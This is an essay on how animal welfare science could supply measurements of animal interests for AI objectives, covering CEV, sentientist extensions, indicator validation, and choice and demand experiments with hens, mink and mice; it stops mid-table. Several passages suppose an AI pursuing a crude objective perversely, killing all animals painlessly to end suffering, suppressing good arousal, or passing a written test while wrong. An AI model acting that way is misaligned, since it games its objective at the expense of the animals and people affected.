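# Measuring Animal Interests for an AI's Objective: What Animal Welfare Science Can Supply

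## Why an AI might need measurements of animal interests

Animal welfare science is the study of how well or badly animals' lives go for them. It developed from the 1960s onwards around farms and laboratories, where people wanted to know how cages, diets and procedures affected the animals. AI alignment is a younger field, whose researchers try to ensure that artificial intelligence systems pursue the right goals, which in practice has nearly always meant human goals.

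A few writers have proposed that advanced AI should count animals directly, alongside human wishes. What is good or bad for a pig or a hen would then be part of the AI's objective (the quantity or goal that its builders design or train it to pursue), whether or not any human had asked for it. Such a system would need information about animals' interests, meaning anything that makes an animal's life go better or worse for it, whether through feeling, preference or health. Animals cannot describe their interests in words, so the obvious place to look for this information is animal welfare science.

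### Serving animals through human wishes

An AI that serves human wishes helps animals only as far as humans care about them, and how much humans care depends on which wishes count. Most people buy the products of intensive farms, so their present behaviour suggests that they care little. Some alignment theorists look instead to what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer.

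Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, developed the best-known version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A being's extrapolated volition is what it would want if it knew more and reasoned better. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, because he would have asked for box B had he known. Yudkowsky's proposal, usually called CEV, is that a superintelligent AI should act on the wishes that humans would share "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". To work out those wishes, the AI would need a readout of each person's brain or an approximate model of each person's mind, and a way to predict how that mind would change as it learned and reflected.

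CEV extrapolates only living humans. Yudkowsky later defended that choice in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. He argues that reflective humans will decide to give mammals a say if that is right, whereas building it in would make it permanent even if it is a mistake. Extrapolated animals might also have very strange preferences, such as a wish to rule over other, suffering animals. He adds that people who do not care about animals could fairly object to a design that decided the matter against them in advance, since those who do care could use their own share of influence on animals' behalf. He expects animals to be safe under CEV because few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence existed, so even a small minority with strong objections should be able to prevent it.

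Much depends on that forecast, and there is little evidence for it. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret (2023) challenges it with a comparison. Suppose an AI company extrapolated only the volition of its chief executive, or only the volitions of men. Everyone else would then count only as far as those people cared about them after reflection. They might care a great deal, but nobody would accept that risk if the company could include everyone. Moret thinks animals face a greater risk than the people left out in his example, because humans tend to favour those who resemble them and already run factory farms. He also reports an opposing argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that human preferences already include some concern for animals and that it is hard to justify building a machine that cares about animals more than humans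 do.

Nobody can observe whether humanity's extrapolated values would cover all sentient beings, because nobody has carried out the extrapolation. Michael Dickens, an essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, was once fairly confident that they would. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026), he gives an 80 percent chance that a "deep" solution such as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would be good for animals, and a 50 percent chance that current alignment techniques would be. He presents both numbers as speculation.

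An AI would need measurements of animal interests whether its objective included those interests directly or only through the values of reflective humans. If those humans wanted hens to live well, the AI would still need information about what living well is for a hen. Including animal interests directly changes who decides how much the hen counts.

### What the proposals would have to measure

Soenke Ziesche's *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* (2021) makes the most explicit appeal to welfare science. He divides the problem into extracting the values of everyone concerned, aggregating them, and instilling the result in a machine, and leaves the last step to engineers. For extraction, he takes the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI might follow and asks what each would mean for an animal. Following an animal's expressed intentions would require communicating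 with it, which is not yet possible, though AI might provide a way. Following its revealed preferences would require records of what it approaches and avoids. Following its wellbeing would require bodily measures, such as hormonal stress responses, and ideally measures of the brain processes that go with feeling good or bad.

Ziesche also argues that AI would look after animals better than humans do. Humans want meat, eggs, milk, leather and the land where wild animals live, so their judgement about animals is biased and inconsistent. They also know too little about how to ensure animals' welfare, especially in the wild, where an AI might find solutions they have missed. He therefore recommends giving AI systems the raw data of welfare science but withholding the conclusions humans have drawn from it.

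The charge of bias is fair, but raw data would remove less of the bias than Ziesche hopes. Heart rates and movements don't by themselves show which moments were good for the animal. An AI could find patterns in the data unaided, but to identify one of them as suffering it would need some link between data and feeling, and so far humans have supplied those links. Humans also chose which animals to study, and Ziesche notes that bodily measures and wearable sensors are more sophisticated and more widely used for domestic and farm animals than for wild ones. An AI has no appetite for eggs, but that doesn't give it good motives towards hens. Ziesche allows for this when he calls AI a valuable adviser provided that it is well aligned, but that condition assumes much of what the argument set out to secure.

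Aggregation requires still more information because interests conflict. Humans eat animals and destroy their habitats, predators eat prey, and an animal's wishes can conflict with its own health, as when it eats unhealthy food or scratches a wound. In the last case, Ziesche would let the AI override the preference in favour of what the animal would want if it understood the consequences, which amounts to extrapolated volition for animals. He also warns that an AI that aimed only to reduce suffering could succeed by painlessly killing every animal. To prevent this, he gives heavy weight to self-preservation, which he assumes is a preference of every species. He stipulates this weight rather than deriving it from any measurement.

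Moret's own proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, goes furthest. The AI would pursue what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they could think for much longer and in better conditions. By sentient, Moret means capable of pleasant or unpleasant experience, and he would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind, improve the model's knowledge and reasoning without altering the animal, and act on the resulting preferences. Future beings would be included only once they existed, because otherwise the AI could create vast numbers of easily pleased digital minds whose preferences would outweigh everyone else's.

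Moret concedes that nobody has any idea what the extrapolated preferences of a squirrel would look like. In his original paper, Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. In his example of Fred and the diamond, one sentence is enough. A squirrel cannot follow any explanation, so nobody can check the extrapolation by asking the squirrel. Moret does argue that every sentient being at least wants good experiences and wants to be free of bad ones. Welfare science might supply evidence about these basic wants, even if its measurements cannot stand in for everything else an extrapolated squirrel might want.

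The strength of these wants matters too. One objection to including animals is that extrapolated predators might vote for hunting. Moret answers that their prey would also have a say, and that the desire to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest desire any sentient being has. This answer works only if the AI measures the strengths correctly. Moret acknowledges that an AI built to care about suffering might fail to detect it, or might give it the wrong weight, in minds very unlike human ones. He is writing about digital minds, but the same problem arises with shrimp. Partly for this reason, he leaves open whether anyone should try to implement his proposal, all things considered.

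Ziesche and Moret then wrote *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (2025) with Yip Fai Tse and the philosopher Peter Singer. The paper, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, has a much more modest aim. The four authors hold that people should prevent harm to animals when doing so requires no significant sacrifice, and that developers should therefore give AI systems at least "a basic level of concern for animal welfare". According to a summary in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), they object that the standard alignment methods companies already use, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers or on a written list of principles, take no account of animals. They expect chatbots to spread misinformation about animals' needs as a result.

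AI developers, regulators and researchers have begun to take some account of animals. Dickens points out that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude lists the welfare of animals among the many values Claude should weigh. *AI Ethics Guidelines: Time to Include Animals* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act does not mention animals, but that the voluntary code of practice accompanying it gives risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of what companies should look for. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training language models to associate being a good assistant with compassion for animals, and releases a 26-question test of how models reason about animals. But such a test scores what a model writes about animals, so a model could pass it while being badly wrong about what a hen feels.

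Basic concern needs the least measurement of any of these proposals. An AI can recognize that a broken leg is bad for a cow without a fine scale, and a rough comparison is enough when a harm is large and easy to prevent. *Navigating AI-Animal Alignment* (2026), a reply to the commentators Coghlan and Parker, explains that the word "basic" reflected practical constraints and was not meant as a ceiling, and that some applications may call for more concern. More concern soon requires harder comparisons. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* (2026), a newsletter post from the animal advocacy group Anima International, lists several that even animal ethicists cannot settle, such as how to weigh a pig against a shrimp, or how many hours of annoying pain equal one minute of excruciating pain. The post cites one estimate that a human's capacity for welfare is between one and about 100,000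 times that of a chicken. An AI free to pick any figure in that range could justify almost any policy on chickens.

### What it means for a hen to be well

Researchers in both AI and animal welfare are now interested in connecting their fields. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, calls for structured frameworks to assess the physical and mental wellbeing of animals. *AI for One Welfare* (2025), on the role of welfare scientists in building AI tools, notes that alignment work does not yet explicitly consider animal interests. But an AI developer looking to welfare science for a definition of animal welfare would find several. *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools* (van der Staay, Goerlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that after nearly sixty years of research, the field still has no commonly accepted understanding of animal welfare.

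Most of the candidates draw on three themes that David Fraser, a welfare scientist, identified in 2003. The first is biological functioning, by which an animal fares well if it is healthy, grows normally and copes with its surroundings. The second is feeling, by which an animal fares well if its experiences are pleasant on balance. The third is natural living, the opportunity to live the kind of life that suits the species. Another view is based on preference. Marian Dawkins, an Oxford biologist, proposed in 2008 that animals have good welfare if they are healthy and "have what they want", which combines preference with functioning.

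These conceptions often lead to the same conclusion. A hen with an infected foot functions badly, feels pain, cannot scratch for food and would presumably rather be rid of the infection. But the conceptions can conflict, as with a free-range hen who is frightened for most of the day because hawks hunt on her farm. Her biological functioning is excellent, since she has good plumage, lays steadily and carries no disease. She also does well by the standard of natural living, because she forages and dust-bathes under an open sky, and fear of hawks is natural to hens. On the feelings view, though, her life may be going badly. How well she fares on the preference view is unclear, because she chooses to walk out to the range every morning for the best food but would surely choose the same range without hawks if she could.

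An AI would treat this hen differently depending on which conception its designers had chosen. It would leave her alone if its goal were functioning or natural living. If its goal were good feelings, it might plant bushes for cover, or roof over the range and make her life less natural. It would also have to decide how much fear is too much. Van der Staay and colleagues point out that negative emotions are useful because they prompt an animal to deal with a threat, and that an animal can fare well despite them if it is able to respond. A fright that sends the hen under a bush and then passes is an ordinary part of her life, unlike fear that she can do nothing about.

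Much of the field now treats feelings as central to welfare, although without an agreed definition it is risky to speak for a majority. For example, Reimert and colleagues (2023), quoted by van der Staay and colleagues, define welfare as the balance of positive and negative affective states over a chosen period, from hours to a lifetime. Arndt and co-authors (2022) emphasize an animal's ability to adapt, but they describe the goal of adapting as a state that the animal itself perceives as positive.

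The main argument for emphasizing feelings is that they seem to explain why the other things matter. A damaged wing is bad for a hen in a way that a damaged wheel is not bad for a cart, apparently because the hen feels pain and frustration. Natural lives include parasites and starvation, which few people would consider good for an animal, and an animal may prefer food that will make it ill. However, feelings are much harder to observe than disease or growth. And if only feelings count, the only thing wrong with a painless death is the loss of any good experiences that would have followed, which is why Ziesche had to add self-preservation separately. From here on, "welfare" without qualification means how an animal's life feels to the animal.

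### Feelings and the signs of them

An affective state is a feeling that is pleasant or unpleasant for the animal. Scientists tend to call a short one an emotion and a lasting one a mood. Researchers commonly describe these states by their valence, which is whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and their arousal, which is how strongly the body is activated. A hen sprinting towards mealworms and a hen sprinting away from a dog are both highly aroused, but their feelings have opposite valence. A hen dozing in warm dust and a hen standing listless in a bare cage are both at low arousal, and their feelings may also have opposite valence.

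The distinction between arousal and valence matters because some of the easiest things to measure, such as heart rate, respond to arousal. An AI with the objective of keeping the flock's average heart rate low would have reason to prevent the mealworms as well as the dog. The proposals for counting animals most need a measure of valence, and to aggregate in any way they also need its degree, including how bad the fear is and how long it lasts.

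In these proposals, "direct" information comes from the animal, through its choices, calls, posture or hormones, and not from human opinion about what animals are worth or what they probably like. The feeling itself still has to be inferred, because no instrument measures valence. A researcher can measure how long a hen stands frozen after a shadow passes, or how much stress hormone is in her blood, and infer that she is afraid. Scientists call what they observe an indicator of the affective state.

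Even with better technology, researchers would still need to validate indicators of how animals feel. Ziesche regards brain measurement as the most accurate method in principle, while accepting that the science is not advanced enough yet. But a pattern of brain activity would be one more indicator, and researchers would have to establish which patterns go with fear and which with excitement. They can ask people how they feel and match the answers to the scans. With hens, they need another way to show that an indicator has construct validity, meaning that it accurately reflects the state it is supposed to reflect.

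## How scientists check that an indicator tracks a feeling

Welfare scientists borrowed construct validity from psychology, where researchers ask whether a score on an intelligence test reflects intelligence or merely practice. Welfare scientists similarly need to ask whether a limp, a squeal or a hormone level reflects what an animal feels. Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, warns that numbers from a sensor or a quick cage-side check are tempting because they look objective, even when nobody has shown that they track a feeling. She suggests that indicators of doubtful validity may help explain why so few new treatments for pain and depression have come from animal experiments.

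Mason describes five tests that an indicator of a negative state should pass. In each, researchers have some reason to think that their subjects feel worse in one condition than in another, and they look for a matching change in the indicator. The reason and the assumption behind it differ from test to test.

### Five tests

People can report how they feel, so researchers can find out which bodily and behavioural signs accompany a reported state and then look for those signs in animals. Studies of people with nausea, for example, support using heavy salivation, groaning and high blood levels of Substance P, a signalling molecule, as signs of nausea in dogs. This assumes that humans and dogs inherited the relevant biology from a common ancestor. Mendl, Neville and Paul point out in *Bridging the Gap* (2022) that the method relies on two claims: that the sign consistently accompanies the feeling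 in people, and that the link also holds in the other species. The second claim becomes less plausible the more distantly the species is related to humans, which limits the test's use for little-studied animals. Superficial resemblance can mislead even among close relatives, as when people mistake a primate's grimace for a happy smile.

Researchers can instead expose animals to something the animals avoid when they have a choice. Zebrafish keep still and stay close to the walls more often in tank designs they avoid, so Mason accepts both behaviours as signs of a negative state. Researchers who use this method assume that avoidance reflects a bad feeling.

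Another test is whether the indicator changes in circumstances that would have threatened the survival or reproduction of the animal's wild ancestors. For example, mice that lose their mothers too early mouth the cage bars more, which supports repetitive bar-mouthing as a sign of poor welfare. The test assumes that animals evolved to feel bad when their fitness was threatened, and that captive animals still do. Researchers also need to know the species well to apply the test. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, note that male emperor penguins and polar bears fast for long periods as a normal part of their year, and may not feel the chronic hunger that a human would.

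A fourth test uses drugs that alter mood. The elevated plus maze is a raised, cross-shaped platform with two walled arms and two open ones. Anti-anxiety drugs reduce the time rats spend in the walled arms, which suggests that hiding there is a sign of anxiety. This reasoning depends on the drug affecting the animal's feelings as researchers think it does, and results with diazepam, a standard anti-anxiety drug, give some reason for doubt. *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* (Rosso et al., 2024) reanalysed 2,476 results from anxiety tests on mice. On two measures, the number of squares a mouse crossed in an open arena and the number of times it dipped its head into holes in a board, diazepam produced almost equal numbers of positive and negative effects. One difficulty is that a mouse may explore less because it is anxious or because the drug has sedated it.

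The plus maze has had similar problems. *Diazepam causes sedative rather than anxiolytic effects in C57BL/6J mice* (2021) includes an experiment on 81 mice of a common laboratory strain that researchers had first restrained to stress them. Diazepam made no statistically significant difference to how often the mice entered the open arms or how long they spent there. From such a result alone, researchers can't tell whether the maze is a poor measure of anxiety or the drug does not relieve anxiety in these mice.

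Finally, researchers can compare a new indicator with ones they have already validated. Observers use grimace scales to score pain from an animal's face, and Mason cites the finding that these scores rise and fall with tooth-grinding, lameness and a still, hunched posture. This is often the easiest test to run, but it assumes that the older indicators are valid, and any errors in them carry over to the new one.

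An indicator that passes several tests deserves more confidence than one that passes a single test, because the tests rely on different assumptions. In *Animal welfare research is fascinating, ethical, and useful* (2023), Mason gives the example of how much eye white a cow shows. Agnethe-Irén Sandem and colleagues proposed this as a sign of frustration in 2002, then ran three more experiments with other manipulations, including a drug. Mason praises the range of situations but also asks whether future work should rule out arousal as the explanation, since a cow might show more eye white when it is excited by something good.

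### Missed suffering and false alarms

Even a valid indicator can be misleading. Mason would like indicators to be sensitive, responding to every relevant change in a feeling, including small ones, and selective, responding only to the feeling of interest. She says no indicator is perfect on either count. Weight loss can be a valid sign of suffering in a sick laboratory animal, but it is insensitive in acute illness, when an animal may be close to death before it has lost much weight. Fluid in the abdomen can even make a suffering animal heavier. Rat calls show the problem with selectivity. Rats make high-pitched calls at around 50 kilohertz during play and sex, and several lines of evidence link these calls to positive states. But Paul and Mendl report that rats also make a flat version of the call in hostile encounters, so a detector that registered only pitch would misclassify some of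 those encounters as positive.

How much these errors matter depends on how common suffering is. Suppose an indicator flags 80 percent of the animals that are suffering and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that are not. If 100 animals in a group of 1,000 are suffering, it flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900, so only 80 of the 170 flagged animals, or about 47 percent, are suffering. If 500 are suffering, it flags 400 of them and 50 of the others, so about 89 percent of the flagged animals are suffering.

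In general, if *p* is the proportion of animals that are suffering, *s* the proportion of sufferers that the indicator flags, and *f* the proportion of the others that it flags, then the proportion of alarms that are correct is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

An indicator that performs well among sick animals in a clinic, where *p* is high, can therefore give mostly false alarms in a healthy herd. The proportion of animals flagged can also differ from the proportion suffering. In the example, the indicator flags 17 percent of the animals when 10 percent are suffering, and 45 percent when half are. Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can correct for this by subtracting *f* from the flagged proportion and dividing the result by *s* minus *f*. For the first group, that is 0.07 divided by 0.70, or 10 percent.

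Scientists have difficulty measuring *s* and *f* because they can't say that an indicator flags 80 percent of suffering animals without already knowing which animals are suffering. Doctors can often check a quick test for a disease against a slower, more accurate one. Welfare scientists have no such test for feelings, so they must estimate *s* and *f* by assuming that some animals, such as those recovering from surgery without painkillers, are suffering.

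### The problem of other minds

Philosophers call the privacy of experience the problem of other minds. The problem also applies to people, but researchers generally accept people's descriptions of their experiences as good but fallible evidence. Browning (2023), in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, calls animal feelings a "hidden" target of measurement. Researchers can't check an indicator of a hen's fear against more direct measurements, as ecologists can with an indicator of biodiversity, which is also hard to measure.

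This leads to a charge of circularity. Suppose researchers assume that isolation distresses hens, find that a hormone rises in isolated hens, and conclude that the rise is a sign of distress. They then find the same rise during transport and conclude that transport distresses hens too. If isolation doesn't distress hens, neither conclusion follows, and further hormone readings wouldn't reveal the mistake. Each of Mason's five tests starts from a similar assumption about feelings. Psychologists who study humans face a similar problem. Richter and Slade (2017) warn that inferring motivation from bodily measures risks circular reasoning and conclusions stronger than the data support.

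Researchers can avoid some circularity when they validate an indicator. Mason's 2023 article criticizes deciding what an indicator means after seeing the results, a practice known as HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"). If less exploration can count as a sign of either anxiety or sedation, a researcher can make almost any result fit. Mason recommends fixing the meaning of a rise or fall before the experiment and dropping any indicator that fails validation. Researchers who follow both rules can still be wrong about what an animal feels, such as whether isolation distresses hens.

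In Browning's procedure for testing such assumptions, researchers begin with a plausible assumption that links a cause or an effect to welfare, then test for a matching change in an indicator of the other type. If they assume a cause, for example, they look for a change in a possible effect. They repeat the test with different assumptions before using the indicator to validate others. Browning illustrates this with a 2015 study of goats by Elodie Briefer and colleagues. The researchers assumed that goats fare better with food than when they can see food but not reach it, and better in company than alone. They recorded ear positions, calls and heart rate in these conditions. If an indicator changes in the expected way with both food and company, Browning thinks welfare is the most likely link, because the two affect a goat in such different ways.

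The reasoning depends on a contrast, drawn from the philosopher William Wimsatt, between chains of argument and independent tests. One bad step ruins a chain, so five steps that each have a 90 percent chance of being sound have only about a 59 percent chance of all being sound. But if three independent tests each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly supporting an indicator, the chance that all three do so is one in a thousand. Many independent tests are therefore very unlikely to agree on the same error. Browning gives the same answer to the charge of circularity in *Assessing Measures of Animal Welfare*. She argues that a change in welfare is the best explanation of why so many measures move together, especially when researchers have deliberately changed the animals' conditions.

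This reply is good to the extent that the tests are independent. Fright, isolation and injury all tend to raise arousal, so an indicator of arousal could pass tests based on all three without tracking valence. Researchers can address this problem by including pleasant events that are just as arousing. Experiments that take several measures on the same hens also help, because they show whether the measures agree.

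Michael Mendl, Elizabeth Paul and their colleagues at Bristol Veterinary School try to replace the opening assumption with a definition. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. By definition, rewards produce positive affective states and punishers produce negative ones. To study a negative state in hens, researchers can then use something that hens have worked to avoid, rather than guess what hens dislike. They treat the state it produces as the "ground truth" and record what changes. Mendl and colleagues suspect that many inconsistent results in the field arise because researchers fail to establish this ground truth.

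The Bristol group use "affective state" to mean something that works like a good or bad feeling, whether or not the animal experiences it. Paul and Mendl say that researchers currently have no reliable access to animals' feelings. If what matters is how an animal's life feels to it, researchers must also infer the experience from the state.

Marian Dawkins, whose definition of welfare leaves out conscious feelings, has pressed this objection hardest. Birch (2022), in *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?*, sets out what he takes to be her best argument. People shown an emotional face too briefly to notice it may still sweat as if afraid. Some people who can't consciously see a face because of brain damage can still guess better than chance whether it is happy or angry. These findings have led some neuroscientists to propose that the brain has an unconscious system for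 defensive responses, separate from the one that produces feelings of fear. Animals' responses might come from a similar unconscious system. Birch finds the evidence suggestive but not overwhelming, since a face that a person did not consciously see could still have caused a conscious feeling. But the possibility need only be credible to undermine confidence in the indicators. Kret, Massen and de Waal (2022), in *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear*, also believe that emotions can exist without feelings.

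This is hard to answer because, by Browning's own standard, independent tests should not share any doubtful assumption, and all the tests on animals rest on the assumption that the states they detect are felt. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (Mason and Lavery, 2022) reviews evidence that spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and unaware humans can, between them, withdraw from harmful stimuli, react less after painkillers, and even learn simple responses through rewards and punishments. An indicator based on such reactions could therefore pass both the avoidance test and the drug test without any feeling being involved. An intact hen may still feel something when she pulls her foot away, but pulling it away is weak evidence that she does.

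Mason accepts that validation will never fully solve the problem of other minds, but she claims that it makes the assumptions explicit and reduces errors. Browning adds that even someone who doubts all the indicators can rank them by how well they have survived testing, since the doubt applies equally to all of them. That last claim seems slightly too strong, because the doubt may be greater for some indicators than for others. Mason and Lavery think that some abilities, such as certain uses of working memory, are more likely than reflexes to require consciousness.

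The replies work best for an animal that scientists already have other grounds to consider sentient. Many scientists think those grounds are good for mammals and birds. If they are, agreement among different tests is evidence that a particular sign accompanies a bad feeling. The tests do much less to establish that an animal feels anything at all. Birch would still keep consciousness in the definition of welfare and try to improve the methods. A paramecium, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, backs away from acid, but he thinks ignoring its states is at worst far less serious than ignoring those of a conscious animal.

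### Worse, and how much worse

Most validation experiments compare two conditions. They can show that mice feel worse after surgery without a painkiller than with one, but not whether the pain is mild or severe. Laboratories need to know which, because the European Union's directive on animal experiments grades procedures by severity. The directive defines a mild procedure as one that causes only short-term mild pain, suffering or distress, and lists procedures that belong in each grade. Mason objects that the directive gives no evidence for these judgements. For instance, it treats conventional cages as neutral, although she cites evidence that they cause cumulative stress. A list of procedures also doesn't account for the surgeon's skill or the mouse's temperament.

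Some guidelines also include signs from the animals themselves, but usually only clinical ones, and the guidelines don't explain what makes a sign mild or severe. Mason quotes a 2023 paper by Reiber and colleagues, who say the field still has no gold standard for severity, meaning a combination of measures that reflects "the actual truth about severity" and that scientists could use to check other measures.

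She suggests adapting the five tests to this harder task. Patients with a disease could report whether their suffering was mild, moderate or severe, and researchers could look for the signs that accompany each level in animals with the same disease. Researchers could also expose animals to situations that range from slightly to intensely aversive, or measure how much of a drug it takes to change an indicator. If a very low dose is enough, the indicator probably reflects a mild state, and if only the maximum dose works, it probably reflects a severe one.

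Each suggestion would help, but none supplies a complete scale. The comparison with patients assumes that a sign of severe pain in people is also a sign of severe pain in mice, which is a stronger assumption than that it is a sign of pain at all. A series of increasingly aversive situations gives an order but doesn't show how far apart the steps are. The dose method depends on the strength of the drug as well as that of the feeling, and sedation could confound it as it does the ordinary drug test.

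An ordinal scale ranks grades without establishing the distances between them. On an interval scale the distances are meaningful, and a ratio scale also has a true zero, so that one animal's suffering could be twice another's. Browning gives the example of choosing whether to improve the lives of laying hens by 10 percent or those of intensively farmed pigs by 15 percent, which an ordinal scale cannot settle. In *The measurability of subjective animal welfare* (2022), she argues that all three kinds of scale could in principle represent welfare. If she is right, it is reasonable to look for a ratio scale, but researchers would still have to show that a particular indicator provides one. For example, a grimace score of four does not necessarily mean twice as much pain as a score of two.

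Comparisons between animals raise a further problem, which Browning (2023) describes in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*. If one pig squeals twice as much as another during the same procedure, the recordings don't show whether it is in more pain or simply squeals more readily.

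## Choice experiments: what animals prefer and what they will pay

One way to find out what matters to an animal is to let it choose. In humans, feelings motivate behaviour. If the same is true of other animals, as Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough argue in *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, measuring what they prefer will reveal what gives them pleasure. Researchers can also use choices to rank things as different as food, company and space. They can try to measure how much an animal wants each one by seeing how hard it will work for it or what it will give up for it, which most validation experiments don't attempt.

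### Choosing and paying

In a simple preference test, researchers first let a hen explore a T-shaped corridor with a different kind of floor at the end of each arm. They then put her at the foot of the T and record which arm she enters first, or where she spends more time, over several trials. They also swap the floors, because a hen that always turned left would otherwise seem to prefer whatever lay on the left.

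Hens choose fairly consistently. *The Gordon Memorial Lecture* (Nicol, 2023) describes an experiment at Bristol in which hens chose repeatedly between pairs of environments that differed in what they provided for foraging, perching and nesting. A hen was likely to pick the same environment in a pair at least five times out of six, which would happen only about 22 percent of the time if she chose at random. The hens' choices were also transitive more often than chance would predict, meaning that a hen that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C. This suggests that she was comparing all three on a common scale.

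A preference test can fail to detect a preference that animals have. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) mentions mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. In a T-shaped maze, mice from the same group visited both arms equally and hardly drank anything. Someone who saw only the maze results might have concluded that the mice had no preference.

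Even a consistent choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. A hen that picks litter over wire every time may mind the wire a great deal or hardly at all. To measure the strength, researchers use a motivation test, in which the animal has to work for the resource. They train it to press a lever, peck a key or push through a door, then increase the effort in stages by requiring more presses or adding weight to the door. At each stage, they record how much of the resource the animal still takes. Plotting that amount against the effort required gives a demand curve, an idea that welfare scientists borrowed from economics.

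The steepness of the curve is its elasticity:

elasticity = −(change in log amount) / (change in log price).

Suppose the number of lever presses required for each visit doubles from 10 to 20. If a hen cuts her visits to a feeder from 40 a day to 36, the elasticity of her demand is about 0.15. If she cuts her visits to a perch from 40 a day to 10, it is 2. Economists call demand inelastic when this number is below 1 and elastic when it is above 1. People keep buying bread when its price rises but give up luxuries, so some welfare scientists treat inelastic demand as a sign of a necessity.

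A "necessity" in this sense may be something the animal does not need to survive. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* (Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues, 2020) repeats an example from Marian Dawkins about a caged bird whose wild relatives migrate in autumn. The caged bird has all the food it needs and would gain nothing by flying south, but its urge to migrate may still be strong enough to make it suffer.

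Researchers can also record the most work an animal will do before it gives up, measured as the heaviest door it will push or the largest number of presses it will make. A weight in kilograms means little by itself, so they often compare it with how hard the same animal will work for food. Monckton, van Staaveren and colleagues (2020), in *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?*, did this with 24 turkeys and doors weighted with up to 40 percent of a bird's body weight. All the turkeys pushed the heaviest door for feed, but they did not all do so for any of the floors, which included fresh wood shavings, soiled shavings and bare rubber mats. The birds worked equally hard for every floor. However, adding weight to the door had no detectable effect on how often they went through it, so the doors may have been too light to measure much beyond a preference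 for feed.

### Mink and the swimming pool

The best-known motivation test concerns mink, which are semiaquatic in the wild but usually have no water to swim in on fur farms. Farmers point to the animals' good health and breeding success as evidence that mink have adapted to cages. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested whether farmed mink would still work for the chance to do what wild mink do.

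The manuscript *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* reports an experiment in which eight male and eight female mink each lived in an ordinary farm cage connected to seven compartments. One led to a pool about 1.5 metres long and half a metre wide, filled with 20 centimetres of water. Five others held an alternative nest of hay, a raised platform, toys, a tunnel, and novel objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed daily. The seventh was empty, to measure how hard the mink would work for extra space alone. The mink could get these things nowhere else. Each entrance door carried no extra weight for a week, and then 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 kilograms for a week each.

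The pool came first on every measure. The mink spent the most effort on it overall, pushed the heaviest door to reach it, and cut their visits to it least as the door became heavier. It also had the largest consumer surplus, the area under the demand curve, which economists use to estimate total benefit. The researchers then blocked access to some of the resources for 24 hours at a time and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of 14 of the mink. Cortisol rose by about 34 percent without the pool and 50 percent without food, but did not rise without the hay nest or the empty compartment. The researchers reported no significant difference between the two increases, but 14 animals are too few to show that losing the pool was as stressful as losing food.

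The demand curves were harder to interpret than this ranking suggests. As the doors became heavier, the mink made fewer visits but stayed longer, so the time they spent with the pool and several other resources hardly changed. A curve based on visits therefore exaggerates how much they gave up. Many mink could also open the heaviest door for several of the resources, which made it hard to compare the most weight they would push for each. The group ran a second experiment on 16 other mink, with doors of up to 3 kilograms and food behind one of them. On average, the mink would push up to about 2.06 kilograms for food, 2 kilograms for the pool and 1.3 kilograms for toys or a tunnel. An average female weighed about 1 kilogram. The difference between food and the pool was not statistically significant, but the mink could stay as long as they liked each time they opened a door, so the result compares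 single visits rather than a whole day's eating and swimming.

Other researchers doubted that mink have a special need to swim. Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *To swim or not to swim*, agree that most mink will work hard for a bath, but point to an experiment in which mink pressed levers for either a bath or a running wheel, and demand for the two was equally elastic. They also report that, in most studies, access to a bath did not reduce the repetitive pacing that caged mink often develop. Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017), in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, also find conflicting evidence across the literature. Mink consistently work hard for swimming water in demand experiments, but other kinds of study indicate that they do not need it.

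These findings are compatible if "need" means something an animal can't do without. A mink could enjoy a pool, work hard to reach it, and still cope without one. Whether an AI should provide the pool would then depend on whether the AI's objective included pleasures or only the relief of distress.

### Mice and the price of a drink

More recent experiments can test animals without removing them from their group. In *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022) kept 12 female mice in a cage connected by a gate to a second cage, where they had to go to drink. The gate admitted one mouse at a time and identified her by a chip under her skin. In one corner of the second cage, a single nose poke opened a door to one liquid. In another corner, a different liquid required one poke on the first day, two on the second, and so on. Each time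 a mouse made the required number of pokes, she could drink for ten seconds. Her run ended when she failed to make the required number on two consecutive days.

| Liquid with rising price | Liquid always available for one poke | Highest price paid (pokes) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Bitter quinine solution | 64, when the run was stopped | 0.23 |
| Apple juice | Water | 22 | 1.52 |
| Water | Sour solution | 22 | 1.35 |
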